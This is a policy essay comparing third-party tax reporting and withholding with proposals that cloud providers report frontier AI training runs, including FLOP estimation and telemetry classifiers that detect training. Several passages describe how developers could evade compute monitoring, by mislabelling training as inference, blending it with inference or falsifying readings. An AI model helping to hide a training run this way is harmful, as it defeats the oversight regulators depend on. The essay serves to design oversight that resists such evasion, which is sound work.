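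This evidence is strong, but the agency randomized only who was audited, not whose income third parties reported. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that income with third-party reports may differ from other income in ways they could not measure. Danish returns also arrive with the third parties' figures already filled in, so a person who does nothing files a correct return for that income. Understating a salary in Denmark means replacing a correct number with a false one, which may be harder to do or to excuse than entering a wrong number on a blank line, as an American would. Some of the Danish honesty may therefore come from the filled-in return and would not appear in a country that only collects reports.

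The researchers treated income as third-party reported only up to the amount on the third party's report. Suppose an employer pays a worker 100 kroner, reports 80 and hands over the other 20 in cash, and the worker also reports 80. If the auditors find the missing 20, it counts as evasion of self-reported income. The very low rates in the table therefore mean that people rarely contradict a third party's report, not that the reports were complete. Whether they were complete depends on why employers report truthfully. Similarly, a developer might never contradict its cloud provider's report and still benefit from everything the provider left out.

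### Separating reporting from withholding

Kleven and colleagues also compared income that third parties only reported with income on which they also withheld tax. The evasion rate was 2.1 percent with reporting alone and 0.2 percent with both. In Denmark, as in the United States, evasion is far lower where third parties report income, and lower still where they also withhold. The two groups again contain different kinds of income, since one is mostly salaries and pensions and the other includes dividends and self-employment income.

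Governments usually introduce reporting and withholding together, so changes in the law rarely show the effect of either one alone. American states adopted withholding for their own income taxes at different times between 1948 and 1987. Bagchi and Dušek (2021), in *The effects of introducing withholding and third-party reporting on tax collections*, tracked each state's revenue before and after the change and found that, holding tax rates constant, it rose by about 29 percent immediately and stayed higher. The estimate depends on the method. Their working paper, *Third-party Reporting and Tax Collections* (2021), put the increase at 22 percent, and an earlier paper, *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (Dušek, 2006), put it at 24 percent.

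Each of these effects is large. If better compliance raises a state's revenue by 29 percent, the state was previously collecting at most 78 percent of what it was owed, even if it collected every dollar afterward. Bagchi and Dušek considered whether changes in the tax base or tougher enforcement could explain the increase and found little support for either.

They also found some evidence that many more people filed returns. This is encouraging for a government worried about developers who never come forward, but withholding could have caused the increase even without the employers' reports, because a worker whose employer has already sent in the tax gains little by not filing. The study shows that involving employers raises a great deal of money, but not how much of it a state would have raised by asking employers only for information.

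The same problem affects a more recent Pennsylvania law, Act 32, which required employers to withhold local income tax from all their employees from January 2012. The law also replaced many local tax collectors with one for each county. Bagchi (2025), in *The Effects of Introducing Withholding on Tax Compliance*, estimates that collections rose by about 9 percent, down from 13 percent in an earlier version, *Withholding Matters*. The increase was larger where fewer residents had been subject to withholding before, which suggests that withholding mattered. It was also larger where the law had merged more of the collectors, so better administration probably contributed too. Employers had already been filing W-2s with the federal government for decades, and the law mainly changed who handed over the money, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a new reporting requirement.

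To isolate the effect of withholding, a researcher has to find people whose withholding changed while the reports about them stayed the same. Boning, in *Does Employer Withholding Affect Tax Compliance, and Why?*, found such a group in the US stimulus of 2009. The government cut most workers' withholding by up to $400 to match a new tax credit, while employers kept filing the same W-2s. It separately mailed $250 checks to people receiving retirement or disability benefits. Someone with both a job and benefits could receive $650 in advance but was entitled to only $400, so had to pay back $250 when filing. Boning compared these households with working households that had received no check.

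On average, people failed to pay about $15 of the extra $250 on time, or 6 percent. They paid most of it over the following months, with interest and penalties, and they were also more likely to file late. Households with savings behaved the same way, so a shortage of cash does not seem to be the reason. The effect is modest, though a larger bill might have caused more trouble. It also concerns whether people pay and file on time, whereas a cloud provider's report would be meant to reveal that a large training run happened at all. Boning also makes the important criticism that researchers often credit information reporting with the good compliance of employees who are also subject to withholding.

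*Taxation, Information and Withholding* (Brockmeyer and Hernandez, 2022) studied sales tax in Costa Rica and found that withholding had a much larger effect there. When a customer pays by card, the card company reports the sale to the tax authority and holds back a percentage as an advance on the shop's tax. Fewer than 150 companies and other agents did this for more than 14,000 firms, so they are a good example of a chokepoint. In August 2011 the government changed the formula for the percentage, which rose for some firms and stayed the same for others. Firms had no time to manipulate their new percentages, because the government based them on old tax returns and announced the change only weeks ahead. The sales tax rate did not change, and card companies kept reporting sales as before.

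Doubling the rate at which card companies withheld tax raised payments from the affected firms by 32 percent and total sales tax revenue by 8 percent. The simplest model of evasion predicts no change, because the government already knew about the card sales and firms could deduct the withheld amount from their tax bills.

About half of the increase came from firms that never deducted the withheld money from their tax bills, and compute reporting has no equivalent of this. The other half came from firms that reported owing more tax, mainly because they claimed less credit for their purchases. Brockmeyer and Hernandez think withholding changed what firms believed about enforcement. A law often requires a third party to report to the tax authority but not to tell the taxpayer what it reported, so a shop owner may not realise how much the authority knows, whereas a monthly statement showing the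 tax withheld makes this obvious.

If they are right, compliance depends on what people believe p to be. Many Costa Rican firms declared less than the card companies had already reported, which would make little sense if they knew about the reports and expected the authority to act on them. The nurse and the carpenter both get copies of the forms filed about them. A law on compute reporting could likewise require the provider to send the developer a copy, which would cost almost nothing and give an honest developer a chance to correct mistakes.

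The first premise is therefore probably right about why people declare the income that others report. Self-employed Danes declared nearly all of that income, even though no tax was withheld from it, but much less of their other income, which is hard to explain by honesty alone. But wage earners comply almost perfectly partly because their tax is withheld and their wages are simple. A government that requires reports without withholding should expect lower compliance than it gets with the W-2.

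### The part that nobody reports

Boning studies changes in withholding while reporting stays the same, as do Brockmeyer and Hernandez. A test closer to the cloud case would introduce reporting where there is no withholding. The United States did this with Form 1099-K, on which card companies tell the IRS the total card payments that a business received.

*Using a natural experiment in the taxicab industry to analyze the effects* (Adhikari, Alm and colleagues, 2022) uses the form to estimate how sole proprietors respond to a new report. Some cities required taxis to accept cards and others did not, so the new form covered a larger share of fares in some places than in others. Comparing taxi businesses in the two groups of cities before and after the form was introduced avoids the main weakness of the IRS table, because everyone in the comparison drives a taxi, is self-employed and has no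 tax withheld. But a driver who has to declare more fares can also claim higher fuel and repair expenses, which the card company knows nothing about, so the useful measure is the change in receipts and expenses together.

Firms in Ecuador had the same opportunity, and many took it. The tax authority compared corporate tax returns with information from third parties and notified firms whose declared revenue was too low. Most firms did not respond, according to *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017). Those that did raised their reported revenue, and if the notice gave the third parties' figure, they matched it. A 2014 version of the study found that firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. On average, a firm that reported another $100,000 of sales would also report another $96,000 of costs, and would owe tax on only $4,000 more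 profit.

Both responses are a problem for the first premise. The firms that ignored the notices show that a mismatch has little effect unless the authority follows it up. The firms that raised their costs behaved much as the evasion model predicts, since they matched third-party reports where these existed and offset the difference on items that no third party had reported. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to help poorer countries collect much more tax, though it could become useful as it covers more transactions.

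Some evidence from Costa Rica points the other way. In a separate part of their study, Brockmeyer and Hernandez looked at firms that third parties began to report on for the first time. These firms also claimed higher costs, but the tax they reported owing still rose considerably. Timing may explain the difference. The Ecuadorian authority wrote to firms about returns they had already filed, so those firms had a specific bill to avoid. The Costa Rican firms were filing new returns, and a third party's report may have been their first sign that the authority knew of them.

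The nurse can't offset a higher figure on the W-2 by inventing the cost of a van, which helps explain why reporting improves compliance more for wages than for business income. A developer likewise has nothing to deduct from its FLOP, but if it rented the chips, it could claim that they spent most of their time running finished models for its users. Like the extra costs that the Ecuadorian firms reported, this claim would reduce the figure that the government cares about without contradicting the provider's bill.

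## What makes a third party a reliable reporter, and whether cloud providers qualify

Third-party reporting works only if the third party has some reason to refuse to collude with the party it reports on. If an employer and a worker agree to report the same false wage, the government has no mismatch to find. The same would be true if a cloud provider and a developer agreed on a false account of how the developer used its rented chips.

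### An agreement to hide wages

Employers and workers have opposing interests in the wage a W-2 reports, which is the usual explanation for why W-2s are accurate, but those interests don't cancel out. The worker would like the form to show a low wage because the worker pays tax on it, while the employer would like it to show a high one because it subtracts wages from its taxable profit.

Suppose a furniture company pays its sales manager $90,000 and the two agree to report only $80,000. The manager pays 22 percent income tax on the last $10,000, each side pays 7.65 percent for Social Security and Medicare, and the company pays 21 percent corporate tax on its profit:

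| Effect of hiding $10,000 of wages | Manager | Company | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax avoided | +$2,200 | | +$2,200 |
| Social Security and Medicare avoided | +$765 | +$765 | +$1,530 |
| Extra corporate tax on $10,765 | | −$2,261 | −$2,261 |
| Total | +$2,965 | −$1,496 | +$1,469 |

The extra corporate tax applies to $10,765 because the company can no longer deduct the hidden wages or the 7.65 percent payroll tax it would have paid on them. The company would want something in return, but if the manager hands back $2,230 in cash, each ends the year about $735 ahead. The manager would also get a slightly smaller Social Security pension, which offsets some of the gain. Even so, a company and manager with these tax rates could share about $1,470 a year by cheating, so opposed interests cannot be the main reason employers report wages honestly.

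Some employers have even less reason to object. If the company disguises the $10,000 as a payment for timber, it keeps most of its deduction, and the joint saving rises to about $3,570. A nonprofit hospital generally pays no corporate tax, so it has no use for the deduction, and the same agreement would save $3,730. Yet large nonprofit hospitals are not known for paying their staff off the books.

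*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) offers a better explanation. It begins with a firm whose employees all promise never to tell the government anything. If they all kept that promise, the firm would report no wages and nobody in it would pay tax. But the promise is hard to keep. A firm of any size needs accurate payroll records, many employees see them, and any one of those employees might show them to the tax authority after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, or by accident.

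Let q be the chance that any one employee gives the firm away, and N the number of employees who know about the cheating. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose q is 2 percent, an invented number. A firm with five employees then has about a 10 percent chance of being detected, and one with 170 employees has about a 97 percent chance. With a 20 percent penalty, evasion stops paying once the chance of detection passes 83 percent, the same threshold as for the carpenter. The firm reaches that threshold at 89 employees, even without random audits.

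Governments can also make q larger. Kleven and colleagues mention that the IRS pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers in cases involving more than $2 million. Laid-off workers have little reason left to protect the firm, and in Japan they can claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions. Each claim helps the government find an employer that was hiding wages.

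The evidence fits the prediction that larger firms cheat less. Danish auditors also examined a random sample of firms, and the evasion they detected fell steeply as the number of employees rose. Kleven and colleagues cite a study of Mexican payroll taxes that found third-party enforcement worked better in larger firms. But larger firms also have professional accountants and reputations to lose, so these comparisons cannot show that large firms cheat less because they fear exposure by their employees.

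*Information Matters in Tax Enforcement* (Lederman and Dugan, 2020) points out that business firms comply more when individuals report on them. It therefore rejects the rival view that firms comply because they are places where people cooperate under the rule of law. If firms were honest by nature, this reporting should make little difference.

The model has an exception that matters more for computing than for tax. If each employee knows only whether the firm misreported their own wage, the firm can cheat for a small group of its best-paid people, who all gain by keeping quiet, and the rest of the staff have nothing to reveal. At a 2 percent risk per person, the group has to stay below 89 people, however large the firm is. In a company of 10,000, that is less than 1 percent of the staff (and somewhat more of the pay), a loss a tax authority can tolerate. Kleven and colleagues think this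 may describe illegal tax shelters at big companies, which only a few key accountants understand. One unreported training run could likewise be a tiny part of a cloud provider's business and still be the run the government most needed to know about.

Many people would know about a large training run, but most of them couldn't tell whether the provider had reported it. A run on 25,000 chips would occupy the provider's technicians, network engineers and account managers for months, as well as the developer's own researchers. An employee gets a copy of her W-2 and can spot a wrong figure, but most of these people would never see what the provider told the government. A reporting law could let the provider's staff check whether a report about a given customer exists, without showing them its contents. It could also pay whistleblowers a share of the fine.

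### Tenants, brokers and crypto exchanges

Tax law does not require everyone who pays money to report it. Tenants generally file nothing about their rent, and the IRS estimated that property owners misreported 62 percent of their income from rents and royalties in 2008 to 2010. Viswanathan (2018), in *Tax Compliance in a Decentralizing Economy*, explains why a new form for tenants would probably not help much. If Congress gave tenants a tax credit of 1 percent of the rent they reported, a tenant paying $24,000 a year would receive $240. A landlord who would otherwise owe up to $5,280 on that rent, at a 22 percent tax rate, could offer the tenant a $500 discount to not file the form, and both would be better off.

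A bank could also please its customers by not reporting their interest, but it would have to make the same secret offer to thousands of strangers, and banks negotiate little with individual savers. Viswanathan calls reporters "centralized" when each deals with many people and each person deals with only a few reporters. Most employers fit this description too. Americans receive an average of about 1.2 W-2s, and in 2012 just over half of workers were at companies with more than 500 employees. The government can monitor and fine a few large reporters more easily than millions of small ones.

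The reporter also has to know the figures that determine the tax. Lederman (2010), in *Reducing Information Gaps to Reduce the Tax Gap*, compares two reporting laws that were about to take effect. One required stockbrokers to report what a customer had originally paid for shares as well as the sale price. Lederman expected this to be very valuable because the two figures together show the taxable profit. The other required online auction sites such as eBay to report how much their busiest sellers took in. She expected this to make little difference because only the seller knows what the goods cost. She had the lowest expectations of proposals that would spread the reporting duty among people who are close to each other, such as requiring recipients of large gifts to report them.

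Even a well-placed reporter is of little use if people can easily avoid it. When Viswanathan was writing, companies such as Uber and Airbnb denied that they were employers. Many of them claimed to fall under a looser reporting rule, which required a payment company to report only people with more than 200 transactions and more than $20,000 a year, so many drivers and hosts received no form. He also warned that cryptocurrencies could remove the intermediary entirely.

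The US Treasury ran into this problem a few years later. An ordinary crypto exchange holds its customers' coins and knows who they are, so it can report their sales much as a stockbroker would. On a decentralised exchange, people keep their own coins and no company acts as a middleman. They trade through software that runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. In December 2024 the Treasury issued a rule that treated as brokers the operators of websites and apps that people use to reach these exchanges. The operators would have had to report their users' sales starting in 2027, and before that to collect names and taxpayer numbers they had never needed.

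Crypto companies objected that a website operator is not a party to the trade, and that users could reach the software some other way. Congress repealed the rule, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The Treasury may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. The industry had powerful political allies by then, so the repeal doesn't prove that the rule would have failed. But Congress kept the reporting duty for exchanges that hold their customers' coins. Those companies already had the records, and customers could not easily do without their services.

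### The case for cloud providers

The large cloud providers are in a position much more like a bank's than a decentralised trading website's. Heim and colleagues want them to protect AI models from theft, record who uses how much computing power, verify certain facts about customers and their models, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Reporting to the government is a separate task that draws on the records. None of this would be completely new to providers, which are already legally required to report child sexual abuse material.

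Heim and colleagues also argue that the duties would affect few companies, because they would apply only to providers that can support large-scale AI development and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A small business that rents a server for its website would not be affected. This would be like requiring employers to file W-2s only for their highest-paid staff.

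Cloud providers also have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is running, much of which they collect for their own purposes, such as planning and marketing. A family that pays its carpenter in cash has no such records. A provider would also find it difficult to falsify these records for one customer, because it uses them to collect payment and report earnings to shareholders.

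However, billing gives a provider information more like what eBay has about a seller than what a stockbroker has about an investor. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis, and part of its neighbor Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. That flat payment would presumably be the same whether Anthropic spent the month training a new model or answering users' questions, so SpaceX would need other data to tell which it was doing.

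### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government could assign a permanent team to each of these companies, which no tax authority could do for every employer.

The other 29 percent is harder to track. Some of it belongs to well-known owners, such as SpaceX and large Chinese companies, but Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of the rest. The world's total was about 20 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip, so the 29 percent came to nearly 6 million. A training run using 25,000 of them would take up less than half a percent of that amount, and a government that watched only the five largest owners could miss it.

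Owning chips and using them are also different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers had for research, training and serving their users:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
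| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| xAI, now called SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 48 percent of the total in the table, nearly all of it owned by other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI ran mostly on their own or their parent company's chips, so slightly more than half of the total had no outside provider. The estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, and that range alone could move the 48 percent several points either way.

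The rented share may grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and projects that they will keep growing faster than the industry as a whole. If the two companies keep renting, providers will have more to report.

Some companies both own AI chips and rent them. Meta has signed agreements to rent from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, including a $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 chips rented from Oracle before it had much capacity of its own. Google, which owns more AI chips than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 more from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

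A developer that both owns and rents chips can choose which of its runs an outsider will know about. It could rent chips to serve its users and train its most sensitive model on chips it owns. A carpenter is in much the same situation when a client files a 1099 for one job but no one files one for a dozen others.

For a developer that has always rented, avoiding cloud providers by building its own data center would be slow and expensive. xAI spent about $6 billion on Colossus in 2024. A new company would need a lot of money to do the same, and would probably attract attention from journalists, power companies and chip sellers. This is much harder than avoiding tax withholding by paying a worker in cash. Other developers might gather small amounts of capacity from many owners, much as crypto traders deal with each other without a central exchange, but they would have to make scattered chips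 work together on a single model.

### When the customer pays the reporter

Unlike a hospital reporting a nurse's wages, a cloud provider would be reporting on a paying customer. The provider gets no tax deduction for filing an accurate report, and it risks annoying that customer.

Stockbrokers report investors' sales to the IRS even though the investors pay them. But a broker has many thousands of clients and would lose little revenue if one left, whereas some cloud providers get much of their revenue from one or two customers. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers accounted for 45 percent and 20 percent of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. The larger of the two had accounted for 72 percent in 2025.

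By Viswanathan's definition, cloud providers are therefore not very centralised in their dealings with the largest developers. OpenAI rents from several providers, and each negotiates directly with it over contracts worth billions. Executives on both sides have many chances to discuss what a report should contain. In this respect, a provider and a large developer are more like the landlord and tenant than the bank and its savers.

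The providers' dependence on their customers may do less harm than these figures suggest. A customer can punish an honest provider only by moving to a less honest one, and there may not be one if the law puts the same duty on all of them. Computing capacity was also scarce in 2026, so a provider that lost a customer could probably have found another. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30 percent that year.

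A provider's reliability also depends on what it has to report. Auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they check also pay them, and much of their work consists of judgments that an auditor worried about losing the client can skew slightly. A provider has less room to skew a count of chips and hours. If it had to report anything that seemed "suspicious" or "high-risk", it would have much more discretion, and a provider with one dominant customer would be tempted to judge that customer's behavior normal.

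A provider that owns part of its customer has a different kind of conflict of interest. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents chips from both. Suppose again that a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a training run. An unrelated provider would want a payment for keeping quiet, and that payment would leave a trace. A provider that owned 27 percent of the developer would gain $13.5 million from the rise in the value of its shares. It would not need a bribe, just as a cousin paid in cash by a family firm doesn't need one because the money stays in the family.

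For a company of Microsoft's size, $13.5 million is too little to risk a scandal over. But a lead in AI could be worth far more than $50 million. If hiding the run were worth $5 billion to the developer, the same shareholder would gain $1.35 billion, and a fixed fine of a few million dollars would not deter it. A sensible law would raise the penalty with the size of the run and require providers to disclose any stake in the customers they report on.

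Some providers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while DeepMind builds rival models, and SpaceX does the same while running its own AI laboratory. A competitor has little reason to protect a rival from the government, which makes it a better reporter than a shareholder. But Anthropic would have good reason to object if a reporting law let Google look closely at what Anthropic was training. Google is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and rival, so it is hard to predict which of these interests would most influence its reporting.

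The conflicts are much weaker when the developer is unknown. At $2 an hour per chip, a run on 25,000 chips for 90 days would cost $108 million. That is a lot for a new company, but only a little over 1 percent of what CoreWeave was earning per year in early 2026, and a far smaller share for Amazon or Microsoft. The provider would probably own no shares in the developer and could easily replace it as a customer. So large providers are most like the bank when they report on developers the government has no other way to learn about, while their reports on OpenAI and Anthropic need more checking.

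### Cutting off computing capacity

A cloud provider controls the chips, so its counterpart to withholding tax is refusing or suspending computing capacity.

Kraakman (1986) named this kind of enforcement in *Gatekeepers*, which discusses making private parties liable when they can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can refuse to sign off on a fraudulent company's books. Similarly, a cloud provider could refuse to rent chips for an unreported training run, which could end the project if the developer has no chips of its own.

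The resemblance to withholding is limited because suspending a customer costs the provider income. The hospital loses very little by sending $209.17 of a paycheck to the government, since it owed the nurse that money anyway. But if Anthropic could stop paying during a suspension, SpaceX would lose about $41 million a day. A provider that had to decide for itself when to suspend a customer would therefore have a financial incentive to wait for more evidence.

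A mistake would also be harder to correct. If the hospital withholds too much, the nurse gets the extra back after filing a return. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they could restart an interrupted run from the last copy, but they would not get back the lost weeks. If the provider cut off computers that were serving a finished model, millions of people who had done nothing wrong might lose a service they relied on.

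One answer is to have providers report and leave the decision to suspend to the government. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, discusses a similar proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels for corporate crime. Gatekeepers would have to report suspected wrongdoing by their clients to regulators, but they would not have to stop it. The proposal borrows from the rules against money laundering. Cloud providers could report facts instead of suspicions, which would take even less courage when the customer is valuable.

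Providers could still follow a simple rule that requires no judgment and refuse capacity until they have verified the developer's notification to the government, as in the arrangement that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes. Backup withholding works the same way. The hospital has to decide only whether it has the carpenter's correct taxpayer number, not whether the carpenter is dishonest. Delaying a contract would also cost less than interrupting one, because the provider would not yet have set the chips aside.

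### Developers that own their chips

Google could not credibly threaten to cut off Google DeepMind for failing to report, or report independently on what DeepMind trains. Heim and colleagues propose applying the duties to in-house computing too, by placing them on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers, which in this case is the developer's own parent company.

This closes a loophole and is fairer to developers that rent, since a law that counted only rented chips would reward companies for building their own data centers. But a company with its own data centers would still be reporting on itself, although with much better records than the carpenter's.

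The comparison with a sole proprietor is therefore too harsh on Google and Meta in one way, because the carpenter can keep a secret alone, while a large company has to share it with many employees. The mechanism that Kleven and colleagues describe could work inside a technology company as it does in the furniture company, provided that enough people knew both about a run and about the company's failure to report it. A large corporation's own tax return is a closer comparison. It rarely omits a whole factory, but it may well include an aggressive tax shelter that only a few people understand. Similarly, I would not expect Google to conceal that it trains AI models, but a small group there might decide that a particular run did not count as a reportable run.

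Outsiders can supply part of the missing check. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold to Meta, just as a timber merchant knows how much wood a carpenter has bought. This works less well for Google, which designs many of its own chips, though other companies help make them. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips rely largely on chip makers' sales and public statements by companies and analysts, and a government with legal powers could surely produce better estimates.

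It is much harder for outsiders to see how a company divides up its chips. Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips Google owns and that about half of Google's AI capacity served its cloud business in 2025, but it can say only that DeepMind's share of Google's capacity was probably between one-third and two-thirds. On Epoch AI's estimate of the chips Google had in operation, the difference between those fractions is more than a million H100 equivalents, over forty times the 25,000 chips in the example. A regulator that wanted to know what those chips were used for would have to ask Google and then find a way to check the answer.

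## Measuring the training run that would be reported

The argument's fourth premise is that cloud providers can measure what they would have to report. The hospital can copy the nurse's wages from its payroll records, but a provider would have to estimate how many operations a customer's chips performed and infer whether they were training a model.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The size of a run follows from four numbers:

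FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

The peak is the most operations a chip can perform each second, according to its maker. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. In a large run it stays well below 100 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold in US laws and proposals, would need

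10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

With 20,000 chips, that takes about 145 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay about $139 million.

The provider knows the 69 million chip-hours exactly, because it bills for them. It doesn't know the 40 percent, and the same bill is consistent with runs of quite different sizes:

| Utilization | Size of a run using 69 million chip-hours | Compared with 10^26 FLOP |
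|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Below |
| 40% | 10^26 FLOP | At the threshold |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP | Above |

Billing data alone therefore can't show whether a run crosses the threshold. The hospital would have a similar problem if it knew how many hours the nurse had worked but had to guess the hourly wage.

Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended a threshold in total operations partly because providers already count chip-hours and can convert them. The conversion is simple, but its accuracy depends on the utilization figure. Nvidia's chips produce a reading labelled "utilization", but it measures the share of time a chip is busy, so it can be near 100 percent while the chip performs 40 percent of its peak operations. More detailed readings from the chip's arithmetic units would make the estimate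 more precise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers building meters into the chips, ideally in a secure area, to count clock cycles or something similar.

The peak depends on how the developer stores its numbers, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. Epoch AI gives the peak of Nvidia's H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. For the 16-bit numbers that developers also use in training, it is about half that, or close to the 10^15 in the example. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations in the same chip-hours without getting a model twice as good. A provider that didn't know about the switch could misestimate the operations by a factor of two, even if it knew the utilization exactly.

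The developer can count in a different way. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's numbers, or parameters, and each token of training data, so

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of data would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer knows the parameter and token counts, but the provider normally knows neither. A government could ask the provider for the chip-hours and the developer for the FLOP, and compare the two. But these counts could differ by a lot even if both were honest, whereas the wages on the nurse's return should match the W-2 to the dollar. For example, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This can add a third to the operations the chips perform, but the developer's formula doesn't count those extra operations. If a developer understated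 its run by 30 percent, the resulting mismatch would therefore prove very little.

The provider's count of chip-hours is more useful as an upper limit on the size of a run, since no chip can exceed its peak speed. A 1099, by contrast, sets a minimum for the income that the carpenter can safely report. With the chips in the example, a customer that rented fewer than 28 million chip-hours can't have used them for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, the threshold is about 14 million chip-hours.

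A law could therefore require providers to report every customer above such a limit, and leave it to the developer to show that its run was smaller or that it wasn't training. Wage withholding also starts with a rough assumption, which the nurse's tax return later corrects. The disadvantage is that the government would receive more reports on runs below the threshold. The earlier example of 25,000 chips running for 90 days uses 54 million chip-hours, but only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. A provider following the chip-hour rule would report this run, even though its estimated FLOP is below the threshold.

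### Telling training from other work

A customer that rented 54 million chip-hours may have used them all to run a finished model for its users (inference) rather than to train one. Workload classification is meant to tell training from inference without looking at the customer's code.

This is possible because training involves extra steps. When a finished model writes text, data passes through it in one direction, called a forward pass. In training, the software also runs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. It then adjusts the parameters. Training therefore uses about three times as much computation and energy for the same amount of text. Chips that train a large model together also have to exchange results at regular intervals, which produces recognisable patterns in their power use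 and network traffic.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether routine chip readings are enough to identify training. They recorded nine readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The readings included power, temperature, memory use and the data moving in and out of the chip. Some runs trained models, and others did inference, mined cryptocurrency, rendered video or ran scientific simulations. A classifier built from these records distinguished training from the other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work.

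Even a 3 percent error rate could produce many false alarms, because most large customers may not be training. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The program would probably flag all 20, along with about 30 of the other 980. The actual results may be better, since the program classifies 30 seconds of activity at a time and would do so hundreds of thousands of times over a job that lasts for months. Random mistakes would average out, but if a certain kind of scientific simulation always resembles training, watching it for longer won't help. The provider could also ask the customers behind the 50 flagged jobs what they were doing.

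Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training as other work. Their program detected most but not all of the disguises that were new to it, and it worked best when several chips were training together.

Their largest machines had eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Training on more chips should be easier to recognise because the chips communicate more, but the provider would also have to work out which machines belong to the same run. If 3,000 machines are all training, they could be working on one large model or 300 small ones. Network traffic could help to distinguish these cases, since machines training the same model constantly exchange data, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests taking measurements from network switches as well as from chips.

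The method also depends on readings that nobody has tampered with. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only its own programs and can't interfere with the software underneath. Large customers sometimes rent whole machines and install their own operating system, which leaves the provider with fewer readings it can trust. A developer that owns its chips could falsify every reading unless the hardware prevented it.

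For those developers, a regulator might measure electricity instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to record the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip, 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. From 930 of these recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they could separate training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in the classifier's training data. The moment when the software updates the parameters was especially easy to recognise. An inspector could use such a probe without trusting the company's software, which makes it promising for data centers that companies like Google and Meta run for themselves. But someone would have to install probes on many chips and make sure that nobody moved them.

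Numerical precision can't reliably distinguish training from inference. People sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models on 8-bit numbers. The paper estimated in 2025 that it could be feasible within three years to monitor whether the parameters in a chip's memory change. This is close to the definition of training, since a model's parameters change during training but not during inference. However, it would also bring the provider closer to the model itself, which is what developers least want anyone to copy.

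Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, even when nobody is hiding anything. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts many problems, software scores its attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, the same kind of computation as answering users. One way Rahman and Tajdari disguised training was to mix it with a lot of inference, and ordinary reinforcement learning would produce a similar mixture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as developers do more computing after pretraining.

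A provider may be able to tell that a customer is training a model, but Heim and colleagues say that it can't find out what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", in which secure hardware processes data that the provider can't read, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. The W-2 doesn't describe the nurse's work either, but the tax authority doesn't need that information. A regulator worried about cyberattacks, however, would want to know whether a developer had trained its model to carry them out.

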